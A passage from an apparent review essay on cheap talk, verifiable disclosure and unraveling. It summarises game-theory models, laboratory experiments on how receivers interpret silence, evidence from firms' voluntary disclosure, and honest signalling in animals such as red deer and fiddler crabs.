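Other models of repeated talk also rely on more than the number of messages. In Ivanov (2015), *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, the receiver chooses a series of tests whose results only the sender sees, so he controls what she knows at each stage and can keep her honest throughout. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (2016) considers a sender who advises one receiver after another. After each period, a noisy signal of what she knew provides an imperfect check on her advice, and she stays honest to protect her credibility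 with later receivers.

### Comparing two products

Suppose a seller has two products, each equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. The buyer pays the expected quality of each, and the seller cares only about the total. She can't credibly say that both are good, but she can credibly say which is better. The buyer then pays 2/3 for that one and 1/3 for the other. The total is 1 whichever she names, so she has no reason to lie. The buyer's squared error in estimating quality, added over both products, falls by a third on average, from 0.167 to 0.111.

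In 2010, Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that informative talk is possible in a model where the facts have several dimensions and the sender's preferences don't depend on them. Forges notes that they used the Borsuk-Ulam theorem from topology. With two dimensions, each possible pair of qualities is a point on a plane, and the seller says which side of a line through their average the truth is on. If she prefers the buyer to believe one side, rotating the line half a turn swaps the sides and reverses her preference, so at some angle in between she must be indifferent.

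The comparison works because the seller gains nothing by naming one product over the other, so the buyer needs to know her preferences precisely to know which question to ask. If she earned twice as much from the second product, she would always say that it was the better one, and he would have to ask a different question. Talk also leaves the total price at 1, so the seller of two excellent products gets no more than the seller of two poor ones.

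### Asking two experts

The receiver can also look for an expert who has no reason to mislead them on a particular question. Suppose a minister must set a tax rate and a level of spending. One adviser wants higher taxes than he does but agrees with him about spending, while the other wants higher spending but agrees with him about taxes. If each adviser's view on one issue doesn't depend on the other issue, the minister can learn the truth about both by asking the first adviser about spending and the second about taxes. Battaglini's 2002 model generalizes this approach, which relies on the minister sharing an interest with each adviser.

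With a single issue, the order in which the experts speak matters. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn can't learn everything if each speaks only once. Consulting both doesn't help him if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, allowing a rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

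If the experts report at the same time, the decision maker can compare their reports. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study two experts who choose what to find out and then report privately. In their example, the experts want the same thing as each other, and the chance that a claim is true starts at 45%. Both run the same test, which moves the chance to 30% or 60%. A lone expert would misreport either result, because she prefers the action the decision maker would take after the other result.

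If one of two experts lies, their reports conflict. The decision-maker can punish the lie without knowing who told it. He can believe the chance is 40% and randomize between two middling actions, which leaves both experts worse off whatever the true result was. Given that belief, these actions are also best for him, so he doesn't have to commit to them in advance.

Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always exists when the experts have the same preferences and choose the test that suits them best, but it may not exist for other tests. The experts in the example wouldn't honestly report the result of a test that revealed the whole truth. Cross-checking therefore helps the experts at least as much as the decision-maker. Cross-checking also depends on the experts acting separately, because both prefer the action that follows the other result and would gain by agreeing beforehand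 to report that result.

### How much can a receiver extract?

Engineers measure a channel by how much information it can carry without error. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, measure the sender in a similar way. They assume that the receiver announces in advance how he will interpret each message, and that an indifferent sender does whatever is worst for the receiver.

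In their example, the sender is low, medium or high. A low sender most wants the receiver to think she is medium, but would rather he think she is low than high. A medium sender is equally happy to be thought medium or high, and a high sender wants him to know the truth. If he believes whatever he is told, low senders say "medium" and medium senders may say "high", so in the worst case he is right only about high senders.

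The receiver does better by announcing that he will treat "medium" as "high". A low sender must then either be honest or be taken for high, so she is honest. The receiver now identifies both low and high senders correctly, so he learns more than he did when he gave each of the three words a separate meaning.

The same method works for long sequences of facts. Two sequences are linked if a sender who has one would be at least as happy for the receiver to believe the other. The receiver can reliably recover only a set of sequences with no links between them. In the example, he can recover at least 2ⁿ of the 3ⁿ sequences of length n. Vora and Kulkarni call the growth rate of the largest such set the sender's information extraction capacity. Over a noisy channel, the receiver can extract information at a rate equal to the smaller of this capacity and the channel's error-free capacity, so improving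 the channel stops helping once its error-free capacity reaches the sender's information extraction capacity.

The receiver can extract nothing from the furnace seller, because every pair of sequences is linked. By this measure, the receiver can also extract nothing from the seller who compares two products, because her honesty depends on telling the truth when she is indifferent.

Long messages can be useful in themselves, though. In *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (2023), Vora and Kulkarni allow a small chance of error. Suppose a teacher reports on 100 students to a university, which knows that 30% of students are outstanding. The teacher gains 1 each time the university mistakes an ordinary student for an outstanding one, and loses 2 each time it mistakes an outstanding student for an ordinary one. If the university believed whatever she said, she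 would report that all 100 were outstanding.

The university can instead accept only reports that praise exactly 30 students, and treat any other report as an arbitrary list of 30. Each ordinary student she praises now takes the place of an outstanding one, so each swap lowers her total payoff by 1. If 33 of her students are outstanding, she has to leave out three, but the share of students misreported this way shrinks as the group grows.

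A report on a single student would reveal nothing, so the length of the message matters. The method also requires that the receiver know how common outstanding students are and stick to his quota, and that the teacher care more about the outstanding students. If swapping an outstanding student for an ordinary one made no difference to the teacher, the teacher would have no reason to praise the right 30. Vora and Kulkarni show that even over a perfect channel, the highest rate at which the receiver can reliably recover the truth is generally below the channel's capacity. When each fact has only two possible values and the sender's payoffs fail their condition, the chance of error approaches 100% whatever the receiver does.

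### How many words does proof need?

Proof is also limited by the messages available. Suppose the manager can prove that her project needs at least a certain share, but only in round figures. With ten possible messages, she can prove "at least 0", "at least 0.1" and so on. She will prove the highest figure she can, since any lower one would get her less than she needs or wants. The table compares the owner's average squared error in this equilibrium with proof to the error in the most informative equilibrium of one-round talk.

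| Messages available | Talk, bias 0.05 | Talk, bias 0.25 | Proof, any positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.000008 |

When the bias is small, talk is a reasonable substitute for coarse proof. Talk with three words is worth more to the owner than proof with two grades. But adding words beyond three doesn't help, while doubling the number of grades of proof always cuts the error by three quarters. Being able to send more detailed messages is therefore worth far more when the sender can prove what she says.

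Unraveling needs few messages. With five types, four certificates and the option of silence are enough. In *Long Persuasion Games*, Forges and Koessler (2006) assume a much richer language to characterize everything that long conversations with proof can achieve. For every set of types that includes her own, the expert must have several different messages that prove she belongs to it, which requires at least 111 messages when there are five types.

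### Talking before proving

Forges and Koessler's main example shows what this extra talk can do. An expert knows which of two equally likely states is true, and a decision-maker chooses one of five options. The first number in each cell is the expert's payoff and the second is the decision-maker's.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
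| State 2 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

Without information, the decision-maker picks C, and the expert gets nothing. Talk without proof doesn't help, even with unlimited rounds or a mediator, because in each state the expert would want to say whatever she was supposed to say in the other. If she can prove the state in a single round, there is an equilibrium in which she always does. She then gets 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the decision-maker gets 10. In her best one-round equilibrium, she sometimes withholds proof of state 1 and gets 2 in both states.

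She can get 3 in both states by first giving an unproven hint about the state that is right three times out of four. If she hints at state 2, the decision-maker picks B. If she hints at state 1, they hold a fair lottery. Half the time he picks D straight away, and half the time she must prove the state. If she proves it, he picks his favourite option, and if she refuses, he picks C.

The hint is credible because she may later have to prove the state. Without that possibility, she would always hint at state 1, because D gives her 4 or 5 and B gives her only 3. The even chance of having to prove the state, which leaves her with 2 or 1, lowers her average to exactly 3, so she has no reason to prefer either hint.

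The decision-maker gets about 8.3 on average, compared with 7 without proof and 10 under full disclosure. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but the extra rounds add another that the expert prefers. More rounds can also reduce disclosure when several parties hold information. In *Long information design*, Koessler, Laclau and colleagues study sellers who compete by demonstrating their products. They find that buyers learn more if each seller has a fixed time to disclose than if there is no deadline.

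Talk can replace proof, at least in part, when interests overlap or when the receiver can compare several claims. It can't when there is only one fact to discuss and the sender wants the same thing whatever that fact is. But even a little proof can make a much longer statement credible, as when the judge in the earlier example checks one of two witnesses at random. The judge needs the lawyer's full claim to know what to check, and he can believe it only because she knows he might check.

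## Do people and firms treat silence as bad news?

Almost all the receivers discussed so far draw the right conclusion from what the sender leaves out. Real people may not notice the omission, or may think little of it. Experimenters can test this by giving every sender a free way to prove what they know and telling every receiver about it. This rules out innocent explanations for silence, so if senders still hide things, the reason must lie with the participants.

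### Guessing a secret number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game very close to the example with five qualities. A computer draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it only to the sender. She can report it or skip. If she reports, the receiver sees the true number, because the software doesn't let her lie. If she skips, he sees a blank space and knows she chose not to report. He then guesses the number, to the nearest half.

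If the secret number is b and the guess is a, the receiver earns 110 − 20|b − a|¹·⁴ points and the sender earns 110 − 20|5 − a|¹·⁴. The receiver therefore wants to guess accurately, while the sender wants the guess to be high. The sender earns 110 points if the guess is 5 and loses 29 if it is 1. In equilibrium, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the report is blank.

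The main sessions, at Harvard Business School, involved 324 people. Each played 45 rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. Some kept the same role throughout, and others switched. Most never learned how a round turned out, but 90 saw the secret number, the guess and their own payoff after every round. Another 212 people played without feedback at New York University. The table, from the online appendix by Jin and colleagues, covers the sessions in which people switched roles and got no feedback.

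| | Theory | Harvard | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who report a 1 | any share | 11% | 6% |
| Senders who report a 2 | 100% | 43% | 40% |
| Senders who report a 3 | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| Senders who report a 4 | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Senders who report a 5 | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Average guess after a blank | 1 | 2.28 | 2.08 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing well below 3, the average of all five numbers. But their guesses were still almost half a point too high at both universities.

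The reporting rates fall in the same order as the steps in the usual account of unraveling. In that account, a seller of quality 2 discloses only once the price buyers pay a silent seller has dropped below 2. In the laboratory, the average guess after a blank report stayed above 2.

Jin and colleagues found the same result with ten numbers instead of five. Receivers guessed 3.42 on average after a blank, when the true average was 2.62.

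### Who is making the mistake?

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the Harvard players what they thought the others had been doing. Senders who had kept the same role believed that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a blank, and the actual average was 2.24. Given guesses that high, a sender with a 2 had no reason to report it. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with reporting the number only if it was higher than the guess they expected after a blank.

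Receivers had less accurate beliefs about senders. Without feedback, they thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, when the true rate was about 43%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3, so they overestimated the chance that the number behind a blank was middling.

Senders withheld more than the theory predicts because receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. Receivers made this mistake even though many of them had also played as senders, since participants switched roles from round to round. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it requires hypothetical thinking. A receiver has to imagine what the sender would have done with each number she might have had, while the sender knows her number and only has to predict the receiver's guess.

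They also tested other explanations. They calculated that a moderate dislike of risk, which might lead receivers to guess a little high to avoid large errors, would raise the best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67. Kindness to the sender doesn't seem to be the reason either. When 26 people guessed again in a version where no sender stood to gain, their average guess rose slightly instead of falling, though the change wasn't statistically significant. Multiplying the stakes by ten didn't reduce receivers' losses as a share of what they could have earned.

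Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive receivers were. In their model, a fully naive receiver thinks a blank is equally likely to hide any of the five numbers, so he guesses 3. Theories of limited strategic reasoning call this level-1 thinking, because it is the best response to a sender who speaks or stays silent at random. Without feedback, the naive share of receivers' beliefs as a group was somewhere between 3% and 59%. The range is wide because players could guess only in steps of one half, so many different beliefs lead to the same guess. Most individuals, however, were estimated to be close to fully naive or not naive at all, so the average guess of 2.28 combines two very different groups.

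A minority of naive receivers can be enough to stop unraveling. Suppose that a share n of the buyers in the earlier example pay 3 for silence, while the rest know which sellers stay silent and pay what their products are worth on average. If sellers of qualities 1 and 2 stay silent, the better-informed buyers pay 1.5, so a silent seller can expect

3n + 1.5(1 − n) = 1.5 + 1.5n.

This is more than 2 if n is above one third, so sellers of quality 2 then do better by staying silent. Sellers of quality 3 still disclose, because they would get less than 3 by staying silent unless every buyer were naive. Naive buyers keep up the price that silent sellers get, as sellers without evidence do in Dye's model. But some buyers here overpay, whereas buyers in Dye's model are right on average.

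### What experience teaches

Feedback after every round greatly reduced the mistake. The average guess after a blank fell to 1.90, and in the last 15 rounds receivers hardly overestimated the number. Senders noticed and moved towards reporting every number except 1.

Receivers seem to have learned from their own errors. Those who saw that they had guessed too high after a blank guessed lower the next time. This is partly because extreme guesses tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But even among people whose previous guess was a moderate 2, 2.5 or 3, finding out that it was too high lowered their next guess by almost half a point. Without feedback, the corresponding drop was less than a tenth of a point.

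Receivers improved much more slowly when they got no feedback or saw only totals for the whole session. Jin and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement over time among people who kept one role and got no feedback.

Even the receivers who got feedback didn't fully understand what senders were doing. At the end, they thought senders reported a 2 about 32% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. They seem to have learned to guess low without learning why. This kind of learning may not carry over to new situations. Li and Schipper varied the number of possible states within a single 2018 experiment and found that subjects had trouble applying what they learned in one version to another.

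The earliest experiment was more favourable to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) let sellers of an asset decide whether to reveal its quality before buyers bid for it. The price and quality of undisclosed items both fell, as the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues call this a valuable test but point out that auctions introduce their own biases, especially when the winner pays what he bid. However, the most optimistic bidder sets the price in an auction, so credulous bidders should have made silence more profitable. The price of undisclosed items still fell, possibly because buyers who overpay in a market lose money and notice it.

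Vague statements cause receivers similar trouble. In a 2011 experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, senders could tell the truth, lie or be vague. Senders with middling information were sometimes vague, and receivers drew the wrong conclusions. Some people may also choose silence because they dislike lying. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) let senders tell the truth, lie or pay to say nothing, and some paid to say nothing.

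### The same messages with and without proof

All senders in the secret-number game had proof, so that game can't show how much proof adds to talk. In 1999 Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz compared talk and proof in a market where theory predicted that talk would make no difference and nobody would trade. When sellers could say anything, buyers traded more than they would have without talk, partly because they believed too much of what they heard. When sellers could withhold information but not lie, their reports converged to what unraveling predicts.

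Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego made the comparison more precise in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019, published in *Econometrica* in 2022). In their experiment, a computer draws a ball from an urn containing two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earns $2 if he guesses the ball's colour correctly. The sender earns $2 if he guesses red, whatever the colour. She can send the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. Under one rule, she may send any of these whatever the ball's colour. Under the other, she may still send no message but can't name the wrong colour, so naming a colour proves it.

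The experiment also varied how firmly the sender was committed to a plan. Before she sees the ball, the sender publicly chooses a plan, which sets the chance of each message for each colour. She then sees the ball and may secretly change the plan. Both players know the probability that the computer will use the original plan, which was 20%, 80% or 100% depending on the session. A school is in a similar position if it announces a grading policy before the exams and might later be tempted to change the grades.

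If the plan hardly binds the sender, the earlier results for talk and proof apply. The receiver should ignore her if she can lie, and he learns the colour every time if she can't.

Now suppose the plan always binds. A sender who can lie should promise to say "red" every time the ball is red, and half the time when it is blue. Half of all "red" messages are then true, which is just enough to make the receiver willing to guess red. He does so two times in three, although only a third of the balls are red. A sender who can't lie can get the same result by staying silent every time the ball is red, and half the time when it is blue. So with full commitment, the ability to prove things should not change how much the receiver learns.

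At New York University, 384 students played 25 rounds each, with full feedback. To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would have made. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless to that receiver and 1 if they always reveal the colour. The table gives the averages for the last ten rounds.

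| Chance that the plan binds | Proof, predicted | Proof, observed | Talk, predicted | Talk, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Commitment made talk more informative and proof less informative, as theory predicts, but the effect on proof was only about a quarter of the predicted size. So even with full commitment, where theory predicts no difference, senders who could prove the colour revealed more than twice as much as senders who could only talk. The gap is even wider when the correlation is calculated from the guesses receivers actually made, at 0.68 with proof and 0.22 with talk under full commitment.

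The clearest comparison comes from the sessions where the plan bound the sender 80% of the time. The revised plans senders made after seeing the ball had an informativeness of 0.99 with proof and 0.02 with talk. Senders in both conditions had the same three messages, payoffs and kind of audience, so almost all of the difference comes from whether they could lie.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the unexpected gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose their public plan as if it didn't bind them. In the talk version of the sessions with 80% commitment, about 30% of the plans were to say "red" whatever the ball's colour, at both stages, before and after the sender saw it, giving up a chance to be believed. In the version with proof, a third of the plans revealed the colour at both stages. The same mistake made talk less informative than predicted and proof more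 informative. A general dislike of lying wouldn't explain this, because senders who could lie would then have revealed more than predicted, and they revealed less.

Receivers also misjudged probabilities, but this accounts for only about a third of the gap. Given how receivers behaved, senders' most profitable plans under full commitment would have had an informativeness of 0.75 with proof and 0.60 with talk alone. On average, senders with proof were about as informative as their most profitable plan, while senders who could only talk were much less informative than theirs.

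When a sender's plan in this experiment made silence usually mean red, receivers who saw silence guessed red 56 percentage points more often if the plan was fully binding than if it was only 20% binding. They evidently understood that a sender who is free to change her plan would not keep quiet about a red ball.

However, the game is a weak test of naivety about silence. A receiver who thinks silence means nothing still believes that blue is twice as likely as red, so he guesses blue, just as a sceptic would. Senders had little to gain by hiding a red ball from either kind of receiver, and those who could revise their plans proved the ball was red about 95% of the time. In the secret-number game, a naive receiver guesses 3 where a sceptic guesses 1, so a sender with a low number can gain by hiding it. Unraveling is therefore most reliable when even a naive receiver would act against a silent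 sender. The employer who hires only on proof of quality is in this position if she would turn away applicants she knew nothing about.

### One card out of two

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment in which the receiver can check only part of what the sender tells him. The sender holds two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and the hand is good if they add up to at least 11. She tells the receiver what both cards are worth, truthfully or not, and he then sees one card. He earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and she earns a point whenever he accepts. In one version he chooses which card to see after hearing her claims, and in the other she chooses. The game is based on Glazer and Rubinstein's models, which predict that the receiver can do equally well in both versions.

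The 192 players, at the University of Nottingham, each played 30 rounds. Senders admitted to only about 20% of their bad hands, and just three of the 96 senders never misreported a hand. Senders generally lied when they had something to gain and often when they didn't, although people may, as Farrell and Rabin remark, lie less than game theory suggests.

Senders also designed their lies well. A sender whose bad hand included one high card usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the low one. When senders chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. When receivers chose which card to check, they picked the one with the higher claim only 65% of the time, although it was usually the better choice.

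Burdea and colleagues calculated how often various rules would have led receivers to the right decision, given how senders behaved in the version where receivers choose the card. The second row in the table follows from their counts of true and false claims.

| Receiver's rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 56% |
| Accept everyone who claims a good hand | 57% |
| Check a random card and accept if it is at least 6 | 75% |
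| Check a random card and accept if the hand is supposedly good and the claim is true | 79% |
| Check the higher claim and accept if the card is at least 7 | 82% |
| As above, but only if the hand is supposedly good and the claim is true | 85% |
| What receivers actually did | 78% |

The claims were almost useless by themselves. Seeing one card helped far more, even if the receiver ignored everything the sender said. But when the receiver could see a card, the claims became useful, because he could use them to choose which card to look at and then compare it with what the sender had said. Checking and talk together raised the share of right decisions from 75% to 85%.

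The experiment had no version without checks, so the second row shows how much claims were worth when senders knew that someone would check. Senders who faced no check might have lied either more or less. In theory, their claims would be as useless as the furnace seller's.

Receivers rejected about 95% of hands when they caught the sender in a lie, but they were worse at reasoning about the card they couldn't see. When the sender chose which card to show and showed a 6, the other card was almost certainly no higher, so the hand was probably bad. Receivers still accepted it more than 40% of the time. This is much like the mistake in the secret-number game, where receivers also failed to ask why the sender had shown them nothing better.

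Receivers did about equally well in the two versions, as the theory had predicted. They made the right decision 78% of the time when they chose the card and 77% when the sender did. When the sender chooses her best card, the receiver learns that the other is no better. A receiver who chooses the card himself can catch a lie about it, but he may pick the wrong card.

Across the experiments, disclosure falls short mostly because receivers judge silence too leniently. Senders with proof mostly act in their own interest, and when they don't, as in the urn game, they often reveal too much. They hide bad news when receivers are likely to be lenient, and stop when receivers learn to be skeptical of silence. The main exception is the sender who doesn't see that she could make her talk credible by committing to a plan, but when she has proof, that mistake doesn't harm the receiver.

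### Firms that keep quiet

Firms in many industries disclose voluntarily but far from completely, and Jin and colleagues review several examples. The laboratory results suggest that naive customers could be one reason disclosure is incomplete. Outside the laboratory, firms may also lack proof or find it expensive to provide, and researchers can't always tell these explanations apart.

Restaurant hygiene grades come closest to the conditions of the theorem. Some cities send restaurants a scorecard that they may post on the door. Any restaurant that has received one has evidence of its grade, and posting it costs almost nothing. Yet many restaurants don't post their grades unless they have to, according to research including a 2018 study by Bederson and colleagues. Since cost and missing evidence are largely ruled out, the remaining explanations are naive diners, diners who have never heard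 of the scheme, and restaurants that see no need to boast. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To modelled the last possibility in 2002 and called it countersignaling. If customers have other information about quality, the best sellers may stay silent to set themselves apart from the merely good.

Many universities also publicize only the rankings in which they did well (Luca and Smith 2015, cited by Jin and colleagues). Someone else has already published the rankings, so here too, neither missing evidence nor the cost of producing it can explain the silence. But applicants can look up the rankings themselves, so a university doesn't hide a ranking by not mentioning it. This makes its silence weaker evidence of naivety than a restaurant's.

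Food labels and health plans are harder to interpret. Many groceries carried no nutritional information until the law required it, and Mathios (2000) studied how that change affected the market for salad dressing. A manufacturer has to analyse its product before it can print a label, so a missing label could reflect cost or ignorance as well as a wish to hide the fat content. Health plans, whose voluntary disclosure Jin (2005) examined, likewise have to collect data on their quality before they can publish any. Competition may also matter, since Board (2009) showed that firms with differentiated products can have strategic reasons not to disclose. Incomplete disclosure in these two markets means that unraveling was not full, but we can't conclude from that alone how customers interpret silence.

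Films provide more direct evidence about the audience. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, a practice known as a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios do this with their worse films, and that moviegoers don't fully infer that such films tend to be worse. Missing evidence can't explain the silence, because a studio with a finished film always has something to show. Cost is an unlikely explanation, because a screening for critics costs little compared with making the film. The study therefore points to naive receivers. Moviegoers have many chances to learn from disappointment, but every film is new, and the laboratory results suggest that people don't easily apply such lessons to the next case.

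Firms can also disclose everything in a form that is hard to understand, which the secret-number game did not allow. Fréchette and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2019 and 2020, in which senders deliberately obscured evidence that they could have presented clearly.

These findings weaken Grossman's case against disclosure laws, which assumed that buyers know what silence means. Receivers in the laboratory largely stopped being naive when they got prompt feedback about what silent senders were hiding, but Jin and colleagues point out that many markets don't provide such feedback. People buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from experience, and a diner can't easily find out after a meal how clean the kitchen was. In markets like these, a disclosure law can tell buyers something they would not have worked out from silence. Where firms stay silent because proof is expensive, the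 same law would mainly make them pay for it.

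## Do animals, colonies and bodies rely on signals that cannot be faked?

Animals also need information that their rivals and mates would gain by misrepresenting, such as who would win a fight. But some signals depend on the body in a way that a weaker animal can't copy. Maynard-Smith and Harper (2003), in *Animal Signals*, call such a signal an index. For example, a cat that arches its back can look only as big as its skeleton, muscles and fur allow. The index is biology's nearest counterpart to hard evidence, because only some types can produce it.

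### How a roar proves size

Red deer stags roar at each other in the mating season. The sound starts in the larynx and travels through the vocal tract to the lips. The vocal tract strengthens certain frequencies, called formants. In a simple tube of length L, neighbouring formants are c/(2L) apart, where c is the speed of sound. A longer vocal tract therefore produces lower, more closely spaced formants.

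A roaring stag pulls his larynx down towards his breastbone. This lengthens the vocal tract and, as *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* points out, makes him sound bigger than he is. But his anatomy limits how far the larynx can drop. Reby and McComb (2003), in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty*, analysed roars from a free-ranging population and found that the lowest formants, reached when the larynx is fully pulled back, were lower in heavier and older stags. Pitch was a poor guide because, although it was higher in young stags than in adults, it didn't fall with weight among adults.

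A stag can roar without fully extending his vocal tract, but he cannot extend it beyond its full length. Each roar therefore proves that he is at least a certain size, just as the label on Grossman's box could understate the number of apples but not overstate it. If rivals judge by the lowest formants, a stag who held back would seem smaller, so every stag has a reason to stretch as far as he can. All of them then exaggerate their size, but rivals can still tell who is bigger. *Roaring High and Low* reports that in Scottish red deer, formant spacing at full stretch is still an honest indicator of size.

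Stags do respond to this information. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues played stags roars with altered formants. When the formants suggested a larger caller, stags paid more attention and roared back more. The experimenters could fake the signal with a loudspeaker, but a stag can lower its larynx only as far as its breastbone, which limits how large it can sound.

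Weight plays a similar part when female *Agelenopsis aperta* spiders fight over a web. In staged contests, they first moved about on the web at a distance, which seems to let each gauge the other's weight. The heavier spider tended to win if the difference was large, and much lighter visitors retreated immediately. Residents had an advantage when the weights were close. Winners also behaved less predictably than losers, possibly because this made opponents misjudge their weight, so spiders may be able to deceive each other even about a physical quality like weight.

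### Impossible to fake, or not worth faking?

Biologists' other main explanation of honesty is cost. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because growing and carrying it would be too great a burden for a weaker bird. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, distinguishes the two explanations by noting that an animal can't fake an index, whereas it could fake a costly signal but wouldn't profit from doing so.

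Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest animals need not pay this cost. In their simplest example, an animal of quality q pays the following cost to send a signal s:

D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and ∞ if s > q.

Suppose an animal can advertise any quality up to its own without harm, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality. This animal has in effect the same options as the stag, so one can think of an index as a signal that carries an infinite penalty for liars and none for everyone else.

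Milder penalties also keep signals honest. Suppose an animal gains 1 for each extra unit of quality that others believe it has, and loses 2 for each unit by which it exaggerates. An animal of quality 3 that advertises 4 gains 1 and loses 2, so it advertises 3 and loses nothing. Lachmann and colleagues prove that honest animals' losses can be as close to zero as one likes, provided that the penalty for exaggerating rises steeply enough near an animal's true quality. Measuring those losses is therefore a poor test of the theory. Researchers would have to alter a signal and measure the penalty for exaggerating.

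Honest signals can still do the sender serious harm when this condition fails. If a chick's begging attracts predators, the danger may be the same whether or not the chick is hungry. Calling must then be dangerous enough to deter less hungry chicks, and the hungry chicks that call face the same danger.

Indices also have to evolve. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, modelled how signals grow and found that natural selection can favour a tight link between quality and signal size because dishonesty reduces fitness. They conclude that this link is the mechanism that keeps animals honest. If so, a signal that animals can't fake today could become fakeable if faking became advantageous. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that the limit on the stag's larynx evolved this way.

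Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, start with a trait that already varies with quality for other reasons. For example, the best tail length for flying might be longer for stronger birds. If a male of quality q has a tail of length a, and females think his quality is p, his fitness is

w = exp(λp) · exp(−½[(a − n(q))/σ]²).

For a male of quality q, n(q) is the best tail length for flying, and it rises by β for each unit of quality. The parameter λ measures how much he gains from females' good opinion, and a smaller σ means a heavier penalty for a tail of the wrong length. In equilibrium, every male except the weakest grows a tail longer than n(q), and the excess approaches λσ²/β as quality rises. The table sets λ and σ to 1.

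| Slope of best tail length against quality (β) | Excess length approached by the best males | Fitness they lose by carrying it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |

When the slope is steep, a weak male could pass as strong only by growing a tail far too long for him, so strong males hardly have to exaggerate. When the slope is shallow, faking is easy, and strong males need extreme tails to stand out. The same process can therefore produce both signals that look like indices and signals that look like handicaps.

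Part of the remaining dispute is about words. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) argues that biologists should reject Zahavi's principle because honest signals needn't be wasteful. Biernaskie and colleagues accept that honest signals can be almost free but still call their theory costly signalling.

### Crabs with regrown claws

Male fiddler crabs have one huge claw, which they use to attract females and fight over burrows. A male who loses it grows another that is about as long, but lighter and more slender. In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000) wrote that they believed these regrown claws were the first example of a dishonest signal that males commonly use on both mates and rivals.

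*Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits in the fiddler crab* (Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell, 2008) measured how hard 48 males with original claws and 38 with regrown ones could pinch. Original claws were stronger. Among males of the same body size, a longer original claw meant a stronger pinch, but a longer regrown claw didn't. The length of a regrown claw still gave some information about its strength, because bigger crabs tend to have both longer claws and a stronger pinch.

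Lailvaux and colleagues also released males near other crabs' burrows and recorded their first fights. Burrow owners with original claws won 92 of 98 fights against intruders with original claws, while owners with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. Intruders with regrown claws did no worse than other intruders. The bluff seems to fail mainly for owners, who can't leave a fight without giving up the burrow.

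Crabs can't tell regrown claws from original ones by sight, so a long claw isn't proof of strength, because it may be regrown. Muramatsu and Koga (2016), in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, recorded 138 fights in a Japanese population where about a fifth of the contestants had regrown claws. These males tended to fight smaller opponents and give up when a fight escalated, and they won 41.7% of their fights against males with original claws.

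Male crabs with original claws often kept fighting opponents who looked stronger. They won 42.9% of their fights against males with longer but regrown claws, and one evicted an owner whose claw was 42.7% longer than his. They also tended to choose opponents whose big claw was on the same side as their own, because these claws lock together more tightly and test strength better. Forgery therefore made claw length less persuasive, but crabs still responded to it.

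### When other animals punish the lie

House sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates fighting ability. A large bib takes very little to grow, so a weak sparrow could presumably grow one. Lachmann and colleagues argue that bibs can stay reliable because other sparrows can check them by coming closer or starting a fight, and they cite studies in which sparrows attacked birds with misleading bibs. A peahen cannot check the quality of a male's genes this way, because it shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will be easy to produce where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and burdensome to produce elsewhere.

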